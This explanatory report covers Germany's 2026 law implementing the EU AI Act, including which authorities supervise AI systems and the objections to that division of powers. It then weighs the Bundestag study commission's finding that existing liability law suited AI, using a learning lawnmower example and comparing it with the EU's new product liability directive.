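Each member state had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, according to the Bundestag's bill of 9 March 2026. Germany missed this deadline by almost a year. Kilian (2024), who heads a certification company, had already called the timetable tight in a statement to the Bundestag's digital committee. The committee responsible for the bill reported on 10 June 2026. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), the Bundestag passed the law on 11 June, the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, consented on 10 July, and the text appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 28 July. The law has been in force since 29 July.

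The choice of the Bundesnetzagentur was not obvious. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2024) examined several candidates and found that the Federal Cartel Office and the BSI lacked the independence that the AI Act requires. The federal data protection commissioner looked more promising at first, but the states' commissioners supervise most private companies' use of data, so companies would still have faced two authorities. Supervising both data protection and AI could also have created a conflict of interest. The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* welcomed the plan to give the task to an existing, independent federal authority.

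Under the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible unless the law names somebody else. The exceptions are extensive:

| AI systems | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|
| No other authority named, for example a private company's recruitment software | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Products under harmonised EU law, such as medical devices | The existing authority for the product |
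| Systems directly connected with regulated financial services | Usually BaFin, the federal financial supervisor |
| High-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, courts and elections | An independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur |
| Systems that state or municipal bodies provide or use | Authorities under state law |
| Systems that media providers use for journalism or advertising | Usually authorities under state law |

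The president of the Bundesnetzagentur chairs the independent chamber, and the vice-presidents are its other members. They accept no instructions and must report to the Bundestag every year. The chamber supervises less than the list of subjects suggests, because the exception for state bodies takes precedence. Most German police officers work for the states, so state authorities will supervise much of the AI that the police use. The chamber also cannot decide whether the police met the legal conditions for using facial recognition in a particular case.

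The authority responsible for the software that ranks job applicants depends on who uses it. The Bundesnetzagentur supervises its use by a private company, and probably by a bank, since choosing staff is not a regulated financial service. If a city administration uses the software, an authority under state law is responsible.

A coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur is meant to coordinate the work of the other authorities. It gives them expert support on request and tries to ensure that they answer general legal questions in the same way. It can also set up a joint committee of federal and state authorities. The agency also receives complaints from the public, forwards them where necessary and tells complainants which authority is responsible.

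When a system breaks the rules in more than one country, the German authorities inform the European Commission and the other member states through the occupational safety institute that the 2020 resolution praised.

### Objections to the division of powers

The Bundesrat wanted a more centralised system. According to the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026), it asked on 27 March 2026 to delete the exception for product authorities, so that the Bundesnetzagentur would also supervise AI in the products those authorities oversee. This would have gone against the study commission's preference for sectoral authorities in the fields where they have the most experience. In a speech to parliament, the federal government defended the existing authorities and pointed to the coordination centre, which would support them and ensure uniform application.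 The exception stayed in the law.

Business associations objected to the number of authorities. DIHK (2026), the umbrella organisation of the chambers of commerce, found the rules on market surveillance partly opaque. In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), Susanne Dehmel of the digital industry association Bitkom, who had been one of the study commission's experts, supported the Bundesnetzagentur's central role but warned of a patchwork across the 16 states. States can reduce this risk by delegating supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur, but they are not obliged to. The coordination centre can advise a state authority that interprets the AI Act differently, but overruling it is not among the centre's listed tasks.

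One exception seems hard to justify on grounds of expertise. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax authority's AI system breaks the law, it needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can use its enforcement powers. It can set the ministry a deadline. If they still disagree when the deadline expires, the ministry takes over the case, although it is responsible for the tax authority.

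Other critics were more concerned about whether the authorities could do the work. Kilian (2026) reported considerable uncertainty among European technology companies and pointed to staffing in market surveillance. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026), the TÜV association, which represents testing companies, welcomed the Bundesnetzagentur's role but called on authorities to build up surveillance and the authorisation of notified bodies quickly. Its members have a commercial interest in this because they sell such tests, but providers that need an outside assessment cannot get one until notified bodies are available. For biometric systems, the BSI is authorising these bodies for the time being, and the national accreditation body assesses them.

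The new structure also leaves data protection law in place. *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, an article by the consultancy Dr. Datenschutz, argues that the data protection authorities usually matter more to companies using AI than the Bundesnetzagentur does. A company whose recruitment software processes applicants' personal data may therefore have to answer to both.

Pappelbaum reports in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* that an attempt to send the law to the mediation committee of the two chambers failed. The Bundestag's committee had responded to doubts about the structure by adding an evaluation clause. Its version requires the government to review the division of responsibilities and the cooperation between authorities within 18 months of the law's entry into force, by the end of January 2028. A review of supervision's effectiveness is due after three years at the latest. Together with the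 law, the Bundestag adopted a resolution calling for efficient and uniform market surveillance.

The European Commission and the national authorities have been able to check compliance and penalise violations since 2 August 2026, according to Bitkom's *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026). The German authorities had received their new powers four days before that date.

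## Did the study commission think AI needed new liability rules?

The study commission saw no urgent need for AI-specific liability rules, because it considered existing law fundamentally suited to compensating people harmed by AI systems. The European Commission disagreed and in 2022 proposed a directive on AI liability, which it later withdrew. The EU did reform its general product liability law, and the new rules cover AI systems from 9 December 2026.

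### The law it started from

Someone whom a machine injures in Germany can base a claim on three kinds of liability:

- Liability for fault: under the civil code, anyone who injures a person or damages property deliberately or carelessly must pay. The injured person normally has to prove the careless act and that it caused the damage. Since 1968 the courts have made this easier in claims against manufacturers. Once the injured person has shown that a product left the factory with a defect, the manufacturer must prove that it was not careless.
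- Product liability: under the Product Liability Act of 1989, a manufacturer pays for injuries and damage to private property if its product was defective, even if nobody was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people can reasonably expect. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.
- Strict liability for particular dangers: the keeper of a car pays for harm that results from its operation, even if the car had no defect and the driver made no mistake. Keepers must carry insurance for this. German law has no such rule for AI in general.

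According to the extracts in Schröder and Röspel, the report's legal chapter lists the Product Liability Act among the laws that already apply to products with learning components. But the 1989 act defined products as movable objects and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether software without a physical carrier was a product.

### A system that changed after sale

Suppose a robotic lawnmower learns from its owner's garden which obstacles it can push through. When new, it reliably stops for anything in its path. Over the next year, it encounters many piles of leaves and receives two software updates. It then fails to stop for a neighbour's child and injures her foot.

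Her parents will find it hard to prove fault. The owner followed the manual and could not see what the mower had learned. The manufacturer has a duty to monitor its products after sale, but the parents would need to know what the company had learned from other customers' complaints.

A claim for a defect is also difficult. Under the 1989 act, the manufacturer does not have to pay if the mower probably did not have the defect when it went on sale. The parents can reply that a mower that could learn to ignore a foot was defective from the start. A court would then have to decide how safe people could expect a learning machine to be in the year the mower was sold.

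The cause may be the leaves, an update or a dirty sensor. If the mower kept no record of its sensor readings, perhaps nobody can find out what went wrong. If the neighbour's car had hit the girl, her parents would only have had to show that the car's operation caused the injury.

### The finding in chapter 5.5

According to the Bundestag, the study commission found in chapter 5.5 of its general report that the existing liability system was fundamentally suited to ensuring compensation for damage from AI systems as well. The commission did "not currently see any urgent need" for new provisions specifically for AI. Both statements are cautious, since they leave open that the existing system may need some repairs and that new rules may become urgent later.

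The members attached one demand to the finding, that those who write standards for AI take particular care to make the systems' internal processes traceable, so that people can prove what happened. In the lawnmower case, a standard might require a log of the sensor readings, the software version and the reason the mower did not stop. An expert could then rule out some possible causes. But the log would help the parents only if they could obtain it, and the chapter's summary does not mention a right to see such records.

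The legal chapter also gives a reason to doubt that standards can deliver this traceability. Its section on public administration states that the considerations behind a decision could not yet be traced in neural networks and learning systems, as they could in older expert systems with fixed rules. The study commission ruled these systems out for official decisions that involve discretion, because a court could not review the reasoning. An injured person faces a similar problem, since a log can show that the mower classified a foot as leaves but not why.

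The members appear to have been less divided over liability than over risk classes. None of the dissenting opinions listed in the Bundestag's summary concerns its passage on liability, and the CDU/CSU's objection to the legal chapter was to the recommendations in chapter 5.7. But the summary lists only objections to its own chapters, so the 71 dissenting opinions in the full report could include one on chapter 5.5.

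### More ambitious plans in the same year

The European Commission had published a report on safety and liability, the *Bericht über die Auswirkungen künstlicher Intelligenz, des Internets der Dinge* (2020), together with the White Paper. It too thought that existing liability laws could in principle cope with new technologies. But it feared that AI's complexity and opacity would leave some victims without compensation they deserved. It considered clarifying that software can be a product, taking account of changes after sale, and easing the burden of proof. For AI applications with a particular risk profile, it asked whether operators should be strictly liable and have to carry insurance.

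The governing parties went further in the September 2020 resolution. They saw no need to rewrite liability law as a whole, and thought that a system that finishes learning before use raises no fundamentally new problem. But for systems that change through updates or learning, the Bundestag wanted lawmakers to adapt the date used to judge whether a product was safe and, if necessary, the definition of a product. It also suggested specifying how safe people may expect an IT system to be, because existing law alone was not enough to determine whether a self-learning system was defective.

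The resolution's most far-reaching demand was strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems. Operators would have been liable for any damage the AI caused to other people's legally protected interests, as keepers of animals and vehicles are. A hospital with a high-risk surgical robot would have had to compensate a patient the robot injured, even if the robot had no defect and the surgeon made no mistake. The governing parties also wanted companies to be able to insure themselves and the same rules to apply to conventional and self-driving cars.

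The European Parliament was considering a similar plan. Axel Voss (2020), a German Christian Democrat and the member responsible for the subject, proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI and fault-based liability for operators of other AI. A hacker who interfered with a system would also have been liable for fault. Parliament adopted a version of the plan on 20 October 2020, eight days before the study commission's report appeared.

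The CDU/CSU and the SPD voted for strict liability in September, but a study commission that included both parties reported in October that new AI rules were not urgent. Both texts support keeping the basic system, but they are hard to reconcile on strict liability unless the commission's members thought it desirable but not urgent.

### Bitkom's case against new rules

The study commission's finding is closer to Bitkom's position. In a September 2020 position paper, *Haftung für Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)*, the association argued that existing law already covered damage from technical devices comprehensively. It wanted liability to depend on how dangerous a device typically is and where people use it. The keeper of a car is liable whether the car runs on diesel, petrol or electricity, so Bitkom saw no reason for a special rule for cars that use AI.

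This is a good argument against making liability depend on whether a product counts as "AI", since a chess program and a braking system have little in common. But it does not address the problem of proof. When a neutral rule requires the injured person to prove a defect, that is harder to do for a neural network than for a ladder.

Bitkom also opposed strict liability with compulsory insurance for high-risk systems. Road and air traffic law already covered self-driving cars and drones, and companies might suddenly face much stricter liability if authorities could keep extending the list of high-risk systems. Bitkom wanted lawmakers to wait until a new high-risk system outside road and air traffic was close to market, and then to regulate only that system's field.

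It also argued that AI mostly assisted people, who could correct its errors, and that AI could prevent human mistakes such as slow reactions. The first point applies to a program that gives a doctor a second opinion, if she has time to check it, but less to a machine that acts on its own. Even if AI reduced the total number of accidents, that would not help people injured in the accidents that still happened.

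The association feared that stricter liability would slow the spread of AI. In its survey of 503 companies with at least 50 employees, 9.4 percent used AI in 2020 and 64 percent were not considering it. These figures do not show whether fear of liability kept companies from using AI.

Bitkom's Susanne Dehmel was only one of the study commission's 38 members, and the similarity between the two positions does not prove that she or her association influenced the finding. When the final report appeared, Bitkom (2020) praised it as a reference work of lasting value.

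### The abandoned AI liability directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed two directives, one on AI liability and one to replace the old product liability rules. Its impact assessment, the *Folgenabschätzung zur Initiative zur zivilrechtlichen Haftung für durch KI verursachte Schäden* (2022), nearly contradicted the study commission. In it, the European Commission expected products with AI to be safer than conventional ones, but considered existing rules, especially national fault rules, unsuited to claims for the accidents that would still happen.

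The AI liability directive would have kept liability based on fault but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered the providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty, the court could under certain conditions have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output, though the company could have rebutted this. The proposal did not include strict liability, which the European Commission wanted to reconsider some years later.

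The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Germany's governing parties promised in their coalition agreement to examine whether and how to adapt liability rules for AI at European level, according to a written statement to the Bundestag on the product liability bill that quotes the agreement.

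### The new product liability law

The other proposal became Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It replaces a directive about 40 years old, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose it, as Wagner explained in an expert opinion for the Bundestag. The German bill is the first comprehensive reform of the country's product liability law since 1989, according to the Lobbyregister (2026), the parliament's register of lobbyists.

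The bill expressly makes software a product. BVMed (2026), the association of medical technology companies, gives operating systems, firmware, applications and AI systems as examples, and includes software that runs in the cloud. Digital content such as an e-book does not count as a product, nor does pure source code.

For the lawnmower case, the directive changes several things:

- Learning: a court must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning when it decides whether the product is defective. A manufacturer that designs a mower able to develop unexpected behaviour remains responsible for the harm this behaviour causes.
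- Updates: the manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that the mower was safe on the day of sale if the defect comes from software or updates under its control, or from the lack of a necessary safety update.
- Evidence: if the parents present a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the mower was defective.
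- Complexity: if the parents still face excessive difficulties because the technology is so complex, they need only show that a defect or its link to the injury is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer has to rebut the presumption.

Consumers can also claim compensation for lost private data. But the directive does not cover every kind of harm from AI. If ranking software unfairly rejects a job applicant, the applicant has suffered no injury or property damage and has to rely on other law, such as the equal treatment act.

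The Bundesrat commented on the government's bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), on 30 January 2026. The Bundestag debated it on 4 March, and its legal affairs committee heard experts on 13 April, according to the *Wortprotokoll der 31* (2026). Hausding (2026) announced in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* that the final vote would take place on 8 October. The Bundestag passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). On 1 December, Nicolas (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

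The bill applies only to products that go on the market from that day, as PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026) points out. The old act will therefore remain relevant for years, since a family may still be using a 2025 mower in the 2030s.

The Federation of German Industries (BDI) objected that the changes, including the removal of liability limits, make a balanced system unfair to industry. In its entry in the Lobbyregister (2026), it warned of abusive lawsuits and demanded that the rules be interpreted narrowly and trade secrets be better protected. A manufacturer may have to disclose details of its software in a case it later wins. But without disclosure, the parents would have to prove a defect without seeing the documents they need, which only the manufacturer holds.

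### How the finding has held up

The study commission was right that lawmakers did not need a separate liability law for AI, at least for injuries and damage to private property. The EU covered these with a general law that treats an AI system like any other software, much as Bitkom had recommended. The failure of the AI liability directive is weaker evidence, because the European Commission dropped it for lack of agreement, not because it had found the existing rules on fault good enough.

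The study commission's claim that existing liability law was fundamentally suited to AI has held up less well. Liability still rests on fault, defect or particular danger, but the EU has changed the definition of a product, the treatment of changes after sale and the burden of proof. The September 2020 resolution had identified the first two as needing adjustment. It also demanded strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, but this has not become law, so the study commission's position has held up better on that point.

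Lawmakers have turned the demand for traceability into law. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and providers and users must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The new product liability law also provides access to evidence, which the summary of chapter 5.5 does not mention. Its presumption for very complex cases takes into account that the cause may be impossible to trace.

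None of this shows how often people harmed by AI have gone uncompensated under the old rules. People who bring claims against users of AI, such as a patient suing a hospital that relied on a faulty diagnostic program, must still generally prove fault under the law that the study commission considered adequate.
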